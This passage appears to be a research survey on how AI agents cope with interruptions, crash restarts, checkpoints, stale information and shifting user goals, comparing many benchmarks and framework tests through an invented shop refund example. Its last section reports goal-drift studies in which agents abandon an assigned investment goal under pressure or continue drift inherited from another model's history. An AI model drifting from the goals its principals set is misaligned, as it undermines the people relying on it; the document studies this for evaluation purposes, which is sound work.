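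In November 2026, Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses while injecting crashes and other faults. The full system kept a record of each action, used keys and checked the receiving service after a crash. It produced repeated effects in 0 of 200 comparable trials, compared with 117 of 200 for each of three simpler systems. The difference cannot come from the model, because every system received the same responses.

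Another version of Xu's system kept the keys but did not check the service after a crash. It produced no duplicates in these trials, but it left the outcome unresolved in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action. In the shop example, the customer would not be refunded twice, but it would be unclear whether the first refund had gone through. The full system ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version. The trials reused only 24 constructed cases and a test service built for the study, so 0 of 200 does not estimate how often real systems fail.

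The same caution applies to UndoBench's recovery rates. With the wrapper that repeated failed calls, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in only about 21 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for the two small Llama models. This suggests that the rate does not measure the models' recovery skill. In the main experiment, only 3 of the 12 tasks used a tool that supported keys. When Sah and colleagues added key support to all 12, the two commercial models' recovery rate with keys rose from 33 to 97 per cent. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 occurred because the model service returned an empty or invalid response before the agent had called any tool.

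## Interruption by the user and restart after a stop

Researchers use "interruption" for two different events. In one, the user speaks while the agent is working, and the agent keeps its history and tools. In the other, the process running the agent ends, perhaps because of a crash, a software update or a long wait for approval, and a new process has to continue from whatever the old one saved. This differs from a single call timing out, which leaves the agent running and able to decide what to do next.

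Both an interruption and a restart can happen in the invented shop. Suppose the agent has checked the customer's identity, paid the $80 refund and opened the second order when the customer writes, "Send it to my office instead." The agent still has its history of what it has done, so it only has to use the new address. Now suppose instead that the server restarts after the payment service pays the refund but before the scaffold records it. The customer's wishes haven't changed, but the new process starts from a record that shows the refund as unpaid.

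Passing a test of how an agent handles user interruptions is little evidence that it will restart correctly after a stop, and vice versa. An agent could respond correctly to the customer's message about the new address and still pay twice after the restart. Even if a system restores every detail after a crash, the parcel could still go to the old address because the model ignored the message.

### New instructions in the middle of a web task

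InterruptBench, published in April 2026, tests only the first kind. *When Users Change Their Mind* describes how its creators took 165 tasks on working copies of a shop, a shop's administration pages, a forum, a code-hosting site and a map. A language model split each task into an initial request and a later message, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. The later message is one of three types:

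- an addition, which supplies a requirement missing from the first request;
- a revision, which corrects a mistake in it;
- a retraction, which withdraws an unnecessary requirement.

The two messages together mean the same as the original task, so the original success checks still apply. The agent first attempts the initial request without interruption, and the harness counts its actions. The harness then replays that run up to 60 per cent of its length, inserts the user's message and lets the agent continue. The main measure is the success rate within k actions of the message:

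SR(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ I[τᵢ ≤ k]

N is the number of tasks, and τᵢ is the number of actions the agent takes after the user's message to satisfy the final request in task i. I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. SR(10) is therefore the share of tasks the agent completes within ten actions of the user's message.

The table shows success on additions for all six models. The comparison runs never receive the later message, but the harness still evaluates them against the full request.

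| Model | Success without the message | Success with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 8% | 22% |

Opus completed about 50 per cent of the tasks within ten actions of the user's message, and only another five percentage points by the thirtieth action. When the user revised the request, Opus succeeded in 54 per cent of tasks if it received the correction and 2 per cent if it did not. The message made less difference for retractions, because agents often satisfied the final request without being told that the user had dropped something.

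The 55 per cent figure doesn't isolate how well Opus copes with interruption. Neither condition gives the agent the complete request at the start, so a run may have failed because the web task was too hard. A third set of runs with the full request given at the start would show how much the interruption lowered the success rate.

The number of actions is better evidence that agents can build on earlier work. On the 21 addition tasks that Opus solved both with and without the message, it took about two fewer actions when interrupted, so it probably wasn't starting over. Haiku took about as many actions overall with the message as without it but wrote about 1,700 more tokens per task. Most of the extra tokens came on tasks it failed either way.

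In another experiment, users supplied the missing information in up to three messages. Opus's success rate rose from 5 per cent with no messages to 42 per cent with three, which is unsurprising because the agent needed the information in every message. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 21.2 to 20.6 per cent after the third message. The paper interprets this as a later update interfering with earlier ones, but the difference is a single task.

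*When Users Change Their Mind* states its most important limit, which is that an interruption leaves the agent and the websites as they were, and all earlier progress still counts. The claim about progress is slightly too strong. In one map task, the agent is comparing walking and driving times when the user adds that the trip starts at Randyland. An unsuccessful run acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. The new starting point did require redoing some earlier work, though only by editing a field and recalculating.

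If a customer asks for store credit after the shop has paid the $80, the agent has a harder problem because it must reverse a payment. InterruptBench does not test this, and most of AGIBenchmark's corrections don't either, because they arrive before the agent has changed anything. The six models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

### Voice agents that lose their place

People interrupt a speaking agent more freely than one that types. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice agents, the newest from October 2026, in 140 conversations each. In 40 of these, the user asks the agent to pause or asks it a question while it is reading out a five-item report. The agent should then continue from where it stopped.

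The resumption rate is the share of cases in which the agent continues its report after an interruption. An agent fails this measure if it starts the whole report again or wrongly claims to have finished it. The omission rate is the share of expected items that the user never hears in full. Suppose an agent has five items to read. It reads two, is cut off during the third, and resumes with the fourth. This counts as resuming, but the omission rate is 20 per cent because the user never hears all of the third item.

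Four of the five agents had average omission rates of at least 23 per cent, which is more than one item per report. One possible cause is that agents treat a sentence as delivered once they have generated it, even if the user spoke before the audio played.

Agents also struggled when users changed their requests while the tools were running. The user began with five requests and then gave one priority, withdrew one or added a sixth. The highest result completion rate, the share of cases in which the agent obtained and announced every result still required, was 55 per cent. Each condition had only 20 cases per agent, and the scores reflect the service's interface as well as the model. Grok Voice 3.0, for example, has to receive all outstanding tool results before it can speak about any of them.

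In the interrupted reports, the tools have already finished, so the danger is that the customer is misinformed. *IHBench* (2026) interrupts voice agents earlier, while they are checking an identity, processing a request or confirming changes, for example. According to the survey *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), IHBench found commercial models more robust than open-weight ones. The survey also notes that few voice benchmarks check the state of the task after an interruption, and that stopping the speech does not necessarily stop an action already in progress. If a customer says "stop" during a refund, the agent may stop talking but still issue the refund.

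### What a checkpoint can restore

Restarting after a stop depends on checkpoints, which are saved copies of a run's state. A checkpoint may include the message history, the agent's position in a workflow, its variables and its files. A new process loads the latest checkpoint and continues from there.

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work an agent must repeat after a failure. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) compared systems that restored a checkpoint with one that restarted from step 1. When step 8 failed, the systems that restored a checkpoint kept all seven completed steps and needed only one extra attempt, while the other system repeated all seven. This result follows almost directly from the design, which saved a checkpoint after every successful step.

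A checkpoint also has limits. *StateM* (2026), which describes a system for tracking an agent's progress through a workflow, states that the system's saved record cannot reconstruct unsaved work, restore the model's hidden context, or automatically reverse actions in the outside world. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores workspace files but likewise cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. It avoids repeating those requests and calls by rebuilding the earlier steps from the log instead of rerunning them.

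The greatest risk is a crash between an outside action and the record of it, a period that Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls "the interval that cannot be closed". A crash can leave a record of a payment that never happened if the shop's scaffold records the refund before sending it, or a payment with no record if it records the refund afterwards. Jarmak's solution is to save the intended action and a unique identifier before acting, so that the new process can retry with the same identifier, as after a timeout.

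Even a complete checkpoint helps only if the agent uses it. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) studied agents whose turns reached a limit before their code had finished. Preserving the agents' variables eliminated missing-variable errors, which had affected 6.2 turns per run, but the agents still started over in 86 per cent of the turns after a cut-off. Telling them which variables had survived reduced that to 31 per cent but did not detectably improve the quality of the final work.

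Restarting from slightly before a failure may work better than continuing from the point of failure. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with tool failures late in a run. Two versions that rolled back to the start of the interrupted turn completed 27 and 29 of 30 goals, while two that continued directly completed 24 and 26. These samples are too small to establish a difference. The rollback also restored the tools to their earlier state, which a shop cannot do with a payment service.

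### Five frameworks, five kinds of resume

Most developers rely on a framework to save and resume runs. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tests five of these frameworks, mostly with scripted steps and no language model, and counts how often each external action happened. The frameworks' documentation gives conflicting accounts of what happens to completed work when a run resumes.

| Framework | What its documentation says | What Khan measured |
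|---|---|---|
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Completed work does not run again | Completed steps with outside effects ran again |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | A resumed run reuses the results of completed tasks | True after a pause, but recorded work ran again after a forced kill |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Code before a wait may run again, so developers must make it safe to repeat | Code before a wait ran again, as documented |

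LangGraph's results show why pauses and crashes need separate tests. An action that happens exactly once when the agent pauses for a person can happen again when the process crashes, even though the developer uses the same software for both. A fourth framework, pydantic-graph, could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step. The fifth, AutoGen AgentChat, was the only one that clearly rejected tampered saved state.

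Pausing for approval can also lead an agent to repeat an action. If the customer's refund were $120, the shop's agent would have to wait for a supervisor. Suppose the supervisor approves it and, because of a fault, ten processes resume the paused run at once. Khan found that each process usually carried out the approved action, so the customer could receive ten refunds. Every process did so in 36 of 40 test settings, and in the other four the number of repeated actions was at least 93 per cent of the maximum. Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in shared storage before it continues. The first one succeeds and the others stop before doing anything.

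These experiments show that the faults exist in particular versions of the software. They don't measure how often users encounter the faults, and Khan makes no claim about that.

### Losing everything on an ordinary restart

A more basic problem is that many systems save nothing that survives a stop. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph and packaged in containers. A container is a self-contained copy of a program that an operator can stop and replace at any time, but an agent framework may need to keep a conversation or a paused run for days.

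Of the 433 systems, 265 need to keep conversations, paused runs or memories for later requests. Restarting the process erases this data in 99 of them (37.4 per cent). For example, a system loses its checkpoints if it keeps them only in the process's own memory. Replacing the container, which happens whenever an operator installs an update, erases the data in 110 of the 265 (41.5 per cent).

A shutdown can also cut off runs in progress. LangGraph's production server gives current runs up to 180 seconds to finish before it shuts down, but Docker, a common container platform, by default kills a program 10 seconds after telling it to stop. The researchers could assess the time allowed for shutdown in eight systems, and it was too short in all of them.

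Most of these findings come from reading code, but Mastouri and colleagues also tested 12 of the systems by restarting, replacing or otherwise disrupting them. Fourteen of the 16 violations they had predicted caused failures, and all seven cases they expected to pass did so, which is good support for the method. The sample is less representative of commercial use because it contains public GitHub projects with at least ten stars, some of which may have few users.

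The study also leaves the double refund largely unmeasured. In 87 systems, the agent acts on the outside world and may resume or retry after a stop. The study could not determine from the code alone whether repeating those actions is harmless, because that depends on what happens at run time.

### Scoring a resumed run

Shen's April 2026 proposal includes a resumption score that measures how many actions the agent repeats, how much of the remaining work it recalls, and how many effects it commits twice. The example of the invented shop shows why all three matter.

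Suppose the agent completes the first five steps of the compliant run, ending with the refund, and then the server stops. The latest checkpoint was saved before the refund. Its short summary records that the customer passed the identity check and is still owed $80, but leaves out the address change. The new process looks up the refund policy again, pays another $80 and reports to the customer, and the second order goes to the old address.

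A more careful agent could start from the same checkpoint, reread the customer's original message and check everything before acting. It repeats the identity check, reopens the first order, looks up the policy again, and sees that the refund has gone out. It then opens the second order, corrects the address and reports. As plain counts, the components are:

| Component | Run that pays again | Run that checks first |
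|---|---|---|
| Completed steps repeated | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Remaining steps recalled and carried out | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Effects committed twice | 1 | 0 |

The better run repeats more steps. Repetition takes time and money, but repeated look-ups are harmless and can prevent a repeated payment. A total that weights all three components equally could hide this, so reporting them separately is safer. Counting the repeated look-ups also requires the log, because they don't change the shop's records.

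### WaitBench's simulated delays

Some stops are deliberate, because an agent that waits a day for a person or a data import shouldn't have to keep running. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) proposes WaitBench to test how agents handle such waits. It keeps the model fixed and varies the scaffold. A simulated clock jumps from event to event, so a day's wait takes minutes. The test software also injects faults, simulates a person who approves or rejects work, checks the final state, and counts model calls, tokens and how long a machine stays occupied.

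| Scenario family | What happens |
|---|---|
| Long wait | A job finishes after 10 seconds, 10 minutes, an hour or a day |
| Race | The awaited event occurs before, during or after the agent registers its wait |
| Crowd | Many agents wait for different events, with decoys among them |
| Handoff | A fresh agent resumes from a task note, the full history or nothing |
| Approval | A person answers late and may reject the first draft |
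| Failure | A worker dies, a job fails, a model refuses or the event never comes |
| Swarm | Some parts of a divided job fail |
| Scale | Up to 10,000 agents wait at once |
| Foreign poster | The requester shares no files or accounts with the worker |

One of the more useful measures is the silent-stall rate, the share of injected failures that nobody would notice before a deadline. Hunt and colleagues have a practical reason to include it, because they work at Corvic, whose software lets agents post tasks on a shared board. Three workers failed in 16 real tasks delegated through that board, and the board recorded all three tasks as done.

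WaitBench is still a design with three small pilots, each using one model. In the pilot on long waits, the cost of repeatedly checking whether a job had finished grew about 165-fold as the wait lengthened, while the cost of sleeping until a notification arrived stayed flat. In the pilot on resuming, a short note could replace the full history only when it listed the facts the agent needed. In one setting, the agent failed in 19 of 20 runs when it used notes it had written on its own. Hunt and colleagues have not run the failure family, the part of the benchmark closest to testing an unexpected crash.

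### Benchmarks that stop an agent and restart it

Very few benchmarks stop an agent in the middle of a task and make it continue. The clearest example is *ContinuityBench*, which adds interruptions to tasks from τ-bench, AppWorld and Terminal-Bench. It first runs each task without interruption, then stops the agent at a controlled point and resumes the unfinished task with the environment as the agent left it. Depending on the condition, the resumed agent receives no earlier context, only a structured summary, or the summary plus the full history of actions. The source benchmark's program grades the result.

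With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, interruption reduced average success by about a third, from 41.7 to 28.0 per cent. Resumed agents lost track of the conversation, repeated unproductive work or followed the extra context too closely. The summary alone beat the summary with the full history in 11 of 18 settings. This is weak evidence that less context is better, because if the two were equally good, the summary alone would still win at least 11 of 18 about a quarter of the time by chance. But it does suggest that adding history does not always improve results.

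Several tests resemble this one but leave out an important part of a restart:

- *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) tells an agent a code, ends the process, and asks a new process for the code. LangGraph, AutoGen and LlamaIndex all pass, but the stop comes between turns, with no tool call or unfinished task to recover.
- *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) kills the tools' process during 200 BFCL tasks while the agent keeps running. The restart also resets the tools' simulated world, so a repeated call cannot duplicate anything outside it.
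- *SecondChance* (2026) restores the environment just after an agent's error and lets a model continue with the history up to that point. *Recovery-Bench* similarly starts agents from the state and history of failed runs. Both test whether a model can repair a mistake, with the relevant history supplied.
- *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ends 540 processes normally or at set points and has new processes read the saved records. None of the 1,080 checks released further work without a valid result, but software made that decision, so the test says little about how a model would continue.

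Restarts can also occur in benchmarks that don't test them. *ResearchGym* (2026), which gives agents long research tasks, resumes runs after technical failures to avoid wasting the work. For agents built with Anthropic's Claude software kit, the built-in resume function was unreliable, so the researchers continued from a shortened record of the earlier session. A run continued this way tests a slightly different agent from an uninterrupted run, and a benchmark should report which runs were resumed.

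The scarcity fits a wider pattern in research on agents that keep information between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, found more attention to storing and retrieving that information than to recovering from errors in it. The survey proposes a test protocol that scores recovery, but so far the protocol exists only as a pilot.

The timing of the stop matters as much as the restart. Jarmak recommends killing the process at five points, from before the work starts to after the system has saved a record that it finished. One of these points is just after the system takes an outside action but before it records that action, which is when the shop's server failed. Xu's trials crashed the software at that point but used recorded model responses, so no model had to work out whether the customer had already been paid.

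## Information and goals that change during a run

An agent with a perfect record of its work can still make a mistake if the world has changed since it made the record. Suppose the agent in the invented shop reads that only refunds above $100 need approval, and a manager then lowers the limit to $50. If the agent pays the customer's $80 refund without approval, it is acting on outdated information, even though it read the policy correctly.

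Two other problems look similar from outside but concern the goal:

| What happens | Example from the shop | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A fact changes and nobody tells the agent | The approval limit falls from $100 to $50 | Checks the limit again before paying |
| The user's intention shifts gradually | A customer who asked for a refund keeps mentioning a party on Saturday, for which a replacement would be more useful | Asks whether the customer would now prefer a replacement |
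| The goal stays the same and the agent drifts away from it | An agent told to handle requests in order of arrival starts serving the angriest customers first | Keeps to the order |

New requests from the user, as in InterruptBench, are easier to handle because the agent learns from the message that something has changed.

A benchmark with a fixed world cannot test either of the first two problems. In τ-bench's shop, the records change only when the agent changes them, and the simulated customer wants the same thing throughout. An agent that reads each record only once therefore gets the same score as one that also rechecks before every payment, however many tasks they attempt. For this reason, Shen regards adding changes during a run as a different category of test, not a minor extension of such benchmarks. An agent can still drift from an unchanged goal in a fixed world if the run is long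 enough and something pulls it off course.

### Stale text in the agent's context

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) formally define stale observations in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*. Let readⱼ(R) be what the agent would get if it read a resource R, such as a file, at step j. An observation oᵢ of R from an earlier step i is stale at step j if it is still in the agent's context and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R). A stale observation causes a failure only if the agent treats it as current.

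One test used 40 questions that an agent answers by reading documents. The harness altered a fact in the documents, let the agent read the altered version, and then immediately restored the original. Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each answered all 40 questions correctly when nothing changed. With the outdated text left in their context, they got 20, 15 and 24 right. An alert naming the changed file raised these scores to 26, 23 and 31. When software replaced the outdated text with the current version, all three models got all 40 right, as expected, since the replacement removes the problem. The alert result is more informative because agents told which file had changed still gave between 9 and 17 wrong answers.

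### How EnvOS changes a value behind the agent's back

In October 2026, Kadu and colleagues used EnvOS, their testing framework, on two kinds of office task. In clinic booking, the agent combines information from emails, a calendar and a booking site to make an appointment, and the location of a session changes. In insurance claims, the agent decides how much to pay, and the policy's limit changes. The correct payment is:

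approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

Suppose a customer claims $900 with a $100 deductible, and the limit falls from $1,000 to $600 while the agent is working. The correct payment falls from $800 to $600.

Each run goes through four stages:

1. The application shows the agent a page with the original value, and the harness records that the page reached the model.
2. When the agent next requests a relevant page, such as the booking form, the application changes the stored value once, without announcing it.
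3. Before the agent's final action, the application shows it either nothing extra or some information that depends on the condition being tested.
4. The agent books the appointment or approves the payment, and a program checks the stored records. The right change must be there exactly once, with no other changes, and the agent's report must match it.

The first stage matters because if the value changed before the agent read it, the agent would never have an outdated copy. The agent can return to the original source at any time.

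A run may also fail because the test is faulty, so EnvOS checks each task before any model attempts it. A scripted agent has to complete the task, which proves that it is still possible after the change. Scripts with deliberate weaknesses have to fail where expected. Further checks confirm that the value changes only once and at the right time, and that the grader rejects damaged records. If a check cannot run, the task is left out of the study. After each run, the harness checks whether the test worked as intended before checking whether the agent succeeded. Separately written code then repeats as much of this assessment as the saved records allow.

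| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link to the source | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

In all ten insurance runs without extra information, Opus 5 looked up the policy again after the change, while Sonnet did so in one. In the clinic, Opus followed the reminder's link in only 1 of 16 runs. Opus may have done better with insurance because of the instructions, not because it is more careful with insurance than with appointments. The insurance instructions mention the policy in force at the time of approval, which hints that the agent should check it then, and the clinic instructions contain no such hint.

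The result of 0 of 16 is also harsh, because many people would behave the same way. Someone booking an appointment rarely reopens the page to check whether the clinic has moved. Kadu and colleagues say that these failures do not show an agent ignoring an update it knew about. The study also does not measure how much the change lowered success, because it did not run the same tasks without the change. In three control runs where an unrelated session moved, Opus succeeded every time.

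The samples are small, with one run per task in each condition, but the clinic result is still convincing. Opus succeeded only when it saw the current location in 13 of the 16 tasks, and only with the reminder in none (p = 0.0002, or 0.003 after correcting for all the tests in the paper). Sonnet's improvement in insurance is significant by itself (p = 0.008) but not after the same correction (p = 0.08). Gemini did better on five tasks when shown the policy and worse on none. This gives p = 0.06, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05 but is the lowest value possible when only five tasks differ. Showing the value also saves the agent from looking it up, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better understanding from that of fewer actions.

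Kadu and colleagues also tested their grader with deliberately corrupted records. In the most independent of these tests, an AI agent that had seen the rules but not the grader's code produced 39 corrupted records and 16 valid ones. The grader caught 25 of the corrupted records, accepted 12 as clean, and rejected 3 of the valid ones. Simple log checks caught only 4 of the corrupted records. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the expected verdicts in this test. In another test, where a model devised the corruptions and the researchers implemented them, the grader accepted none of the 26 corrupted records as clean.

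Real runs are rarely corrupted in these ways, so the misses do not mean that a third of the real results are wrong. Errors in a few runs would not erase a difference as large as 2 against 15. But testing during development found 11 defects, seven of them in code that had already scored a model's run.

### Understanding, finding and isolating changes

EnvOS changes one value, whereas *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a world based on six real cities, in which traffic, weather and opening hours change on a schedule the agent cannot influence. The agent decides when to look things up and when to let time pass. In one task, it arranges dinner for a group, but the restaurant it would first choose becomes unavailable and another extends its opening hours.

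The benchmark includes 149 tasks in matched versions, with the same request and starting conditions in a fixed and a changing world. Nine models attempted each version three times. Zhou and colleagues also gave three of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, a version in which the harness supplied every relevant update. The average success of these three models fell at each stage:

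| Condition | Success | Fall from the previous condition |
|---|---|---|
| The world stays fixed | 21.9% | |
| The world changes and the harness supplies the relevant updates | 16.3% | 5.6 points |
| The agent has to find the relevant changes | 7.2% | 9.1 points |
| The agent has to find them among unrelated changes | 5.4% | 1.8 points |

Performance fell most when models had to find the changes themselves. The drop from having to separate those changes from unrelated events was small and could be partly chance. The first drop, when models were given the updates, reflects more than their understanding, because the changed tasks have different solutions, which may be harder or easier. With updates supplied, models failed between two thirds and all of the tasks they had solved in the fixed world, depending on the number of updates, so many of their successes probably came on tasks they had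 previously failed.

Current agents failed most of these tasks even when nothing changed, which also limits what one can conclude about them. But an agent's success when nothing changed did not predict how well it handled changes. When the agents had to find the changes, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell from 22.8 to 2.7 per cent, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell only from 26.2 to 14.1 per cent.

The logs help explain the failures. Agents made between 72 and 95 per cent of their look-ups in the first third of the available time. After a relevant change, only about a fifth of runs included a look-up aimed at what had changed. Making more look-ups did not consistently help, because agents often looked up the wrong things.

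When the agent had to find the changes, it observed all of them in 14.1 per cent of runs. It made the correct decision in only 43.1 per cent of those runs, and in another 36.4 per cent it reported the changes correctly but still made the wrong decision.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason agents disregard what they have just observed. The researchers collected 100 cases of this from small trained agents doing simulated household tasks. They estimated the agents' beliefs by adding a yes-or-no question to the history, such as whether a key was in a box, and comparing the model's preference for each answer. After acting, but before seeing the result, the agents held a strong and wrong expectation, which the observation weakened only slightly. When the researchers added a correct description of the situation, the agents' beliefs became correct and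 they succeeded more often.

### Why agents cannot simply check everything

Checking the environment again takes time and uses up steps. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, count every check as a step the agent could have spent on the task. They therefore measure the accuracy of the agent's beliefs separately from task success, since an agent could end a run with completely accurate beliefs and a half-finished task.

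Checking again can cause a failure if the environment changes while the model is thinking. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tested agents that click on moving targets. Qwen3.8-27B hit a slowly moving balloon every time when it kept to its original action. When it restarted its reasoning with a newer screenshot, the added delay made it miss every time. Restarting worked when the balloon jumped once and then stayed still.

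### Gaia2 and OSWorld 2.0

Most benchmarks stop the clock while the model generates a response, but *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) lets it run. Its simulated phone has 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a cab service. Events occur at fixed times or a set time after other events, whatever the agent is doing. In one task, the agent has to message several colleagues and order a cab if nobody answers within three minutes. Before each call to the model, the harness adds any waiting notifications to the agent's context. By default, these notifications cover important events but not minor ones.

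The grader doesn't score look-ups, so the agent can make as many as time allows. It checks every action that changes something against a reference list. The agent must use the right tools the right number of times, with the right details. Actions that depend on others must come after them, and some actions must fall within a time window. A judge model assesses free text, such as the body of an email. On 450 runs that people had labelled, the grader matched their labels 98 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a judge model alone.

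Thinking time can greatly affect an agent's score. GPT-5 at high effort had the best overall score, 42.1 per cent, but failed every time-sensitive task. When the harness stopped counting thinking time, its score on those tasks rose to 34.4 per cent. Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking did best on the tasks about adapting to events, also scoring 42.1 per cent. Both models date from 2025.

Gaia2's adaptation tasks are a limited test of how agents handle unannounced changes. In one example, the agent arranges to view a property with a friend, and the user tells it to update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. The agent therefore knows in advance what might change, whereas it gets no warning in EnvOS's clinic.

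*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 realistic desktop tasks, which include information that changes partway through and a simulated user who can answer questions. A typical task takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes a system tested on the benchmark. Each task has several checks, which produce a partial score, and counts as solved only if it gets full marks. In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 20.6 per cent of the tasks but had an average partial score of 54.8 per cent.

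An agent that used one outdated figure but did everything else correctly might lose only a small part of the partial score but would fail the strict measure, so both measures are useful for studying stale information. *OSWorld 2.0* lists adapting to changed requirements among the things agents find hardest, along with tracking many items and resolving conflicting information.

### Measuring how long a false belief lasts

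A pass-or-fail score does not distinguish an agent that notices a change late from one that never notices it. Shen proposes measuring belief revision latency, the number of steps between a change in the world and the agent's first action consistent with the change.

Suppose the shop's agent handles a queue of refunds in runs of 40 steps, and the approval limit falls to $50 at step 10. In four runs, the agent behaves as follows:

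| Run | First action that respects the new limit | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| A | Step 12 | 2 steps |
| B | Step 13 | 3 steps |
| C | Step 14 | 4 steps |
| D | None | Unknown, more than 30 steps |

Leaving out run D gives an average of 3 steps and hides the worst run. Entering 30 for it gives an average of 9.75, which is too low because the agent might have kept ignoring the limit indefinitely. Shen proposes reporting the observed latencies as a distribution and the runs without any revision separately. Here that would mean latencies of 2, 3 and 4 steps, and one run in four with no revision.

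Shen also weights each action an agent takes on a stale belief by its consequences. Reasoning that stays inside the agent counts once, a changed plan twice, and an effect on the outside world three times. If the agent in run D paid five refunds without the required approval, it would score 15 points, three for each refund.

Latency depends on when the agent next has reason to use the information, a weakness of the measure that Shen does not discuss. If no refund between $50 and $100 came up until step 30, even a perfectly informed agent would have a latency of 20 steps. A benchmark would have to give the agent a reason to use the new information soon after each change. It would also have to avoid announcing the change, since, as Shen points out, a message saying that a price has changed would only test reading comprehension.

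Shen considers outdated beliefs about the task's constraints and about what a tool does separately from outdated beliefs about the world. For example, an agent might believe that a tool only previews an email when an update has made it send the email. The agent could then do damage with an action it considers safe.

### Intentions that shift without an announcement

Gradual shifts in what a user wants are harder to test because no one can identify when the goal changed. Shen proposes two measures. Goal alignment latency is the number of steps between a meaningful shift and the agent's first action that fits the new intention. Surface rate is the share of detected shifts that the agent raises with the user instead of adapting without mentioning them.

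An agent could achieve a high surface rate by asking about everything. Shen therefore splits the measure into precision, the share of the agent's questions that concern a real shift, and recall, the share of real shifts that the agent asks about. If a customer's priorities shift five times and the agent asks eight questions, four of them about different real shifts, its precision is 50 per cent and its recall is 80 per cent. A shift counts only if the user would reject the final result if the agent ignored it.

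This requires someone to label the user's true intention at every step. That is possible with a scripted user, but the script's author then decides how many hints are enough, and reasonable people may disagree. *Neither Layer Alone* (2026) suggests storing a goal with explicit conditions under which it remains valid, which would at least give a grader something to check, but it reports no experiments.

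Existing tests come close to covering the problem. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), a different paper from the one that introduced InterruptBench, has users replace and delete requirements during a conversation without ever restating the final version. Agents did worse than in conversations without such changes. Length alone does not explain the decline, because a control with the same number of turns showed a much smaller one. Agents often dropped deleted requirements correctly, so their mistakes did not all come from sticking to old requests. In function-calling tasks, they commonly put a replacement value in the wrong place. But the user states each change in a message, so the test does not measure whether agents can infer a change from hints.

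*BeliefShift* (2026) tracks changing opinions over several sessions. Its measures penalise both models that drift without evidence and models that resist legitimate changes. A benchmark for intentions would also need to penalise both errors, because otherwise an agent could score well by never changing course or by following every passing remark.

### Agents that drift from an unchanged goal

Researchers have studied drift more directly by giving an agent a fixed goal and then pressuring the agent to depart from it. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated investment fund. Some stocks served the assigned goal and others served a competing one. The study distinguished drift through action, such as buying the wrong stocks, from drift through inaction, such as failing to sell stocks that no longer served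 the goal.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. In the main version, the agent has to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urge it to reduce emissions. Drift at step t is:

GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investment − misaligned investment) / total budget

The score is 0 if the agent puts its whole budget into stocks that fit the goal, and 1 if it puts it all into stocks that don't. If it puts 70 per cent into stocks that fit and 30 per cent into stocks that don't, the score is 0.3.

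Menon and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal over 30 steps, while the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed almost no drift. They then had each model take over for ten steps from a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. An agent that resists pressure from the start may therefore still continue drift that is already in its history, although all the takeovers began from the same drifting run.

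In another version, the agent had to reduce emissions until it reached a threshold, then pursue profit. Most models recognised when to switch. But when given a long history from GPT-4o-mini, they typically invested new money for profit while keeping the old environmental stocks. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated its drift within ten steps.

Some of what looks like drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini drifted when its instructions did not explicitly require it to use its whole budget, including stocks it already held. It kept to the goal when the instructions stated this requirement, which made little difference to the other models.

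A drift score also doesn't measure whether the agent should have followed the goal. In a second environment, an emergency room, Menon and colleagues told agents to put insured patients first, even though critically ill patients might die waiting. An agent that started treating the sickest patients first would count as drifting, but a hospital probably wouldn't want to train that behavior out of it. The stock-trading results are easier to interpret, though all the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

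### Telling drift from forgetting

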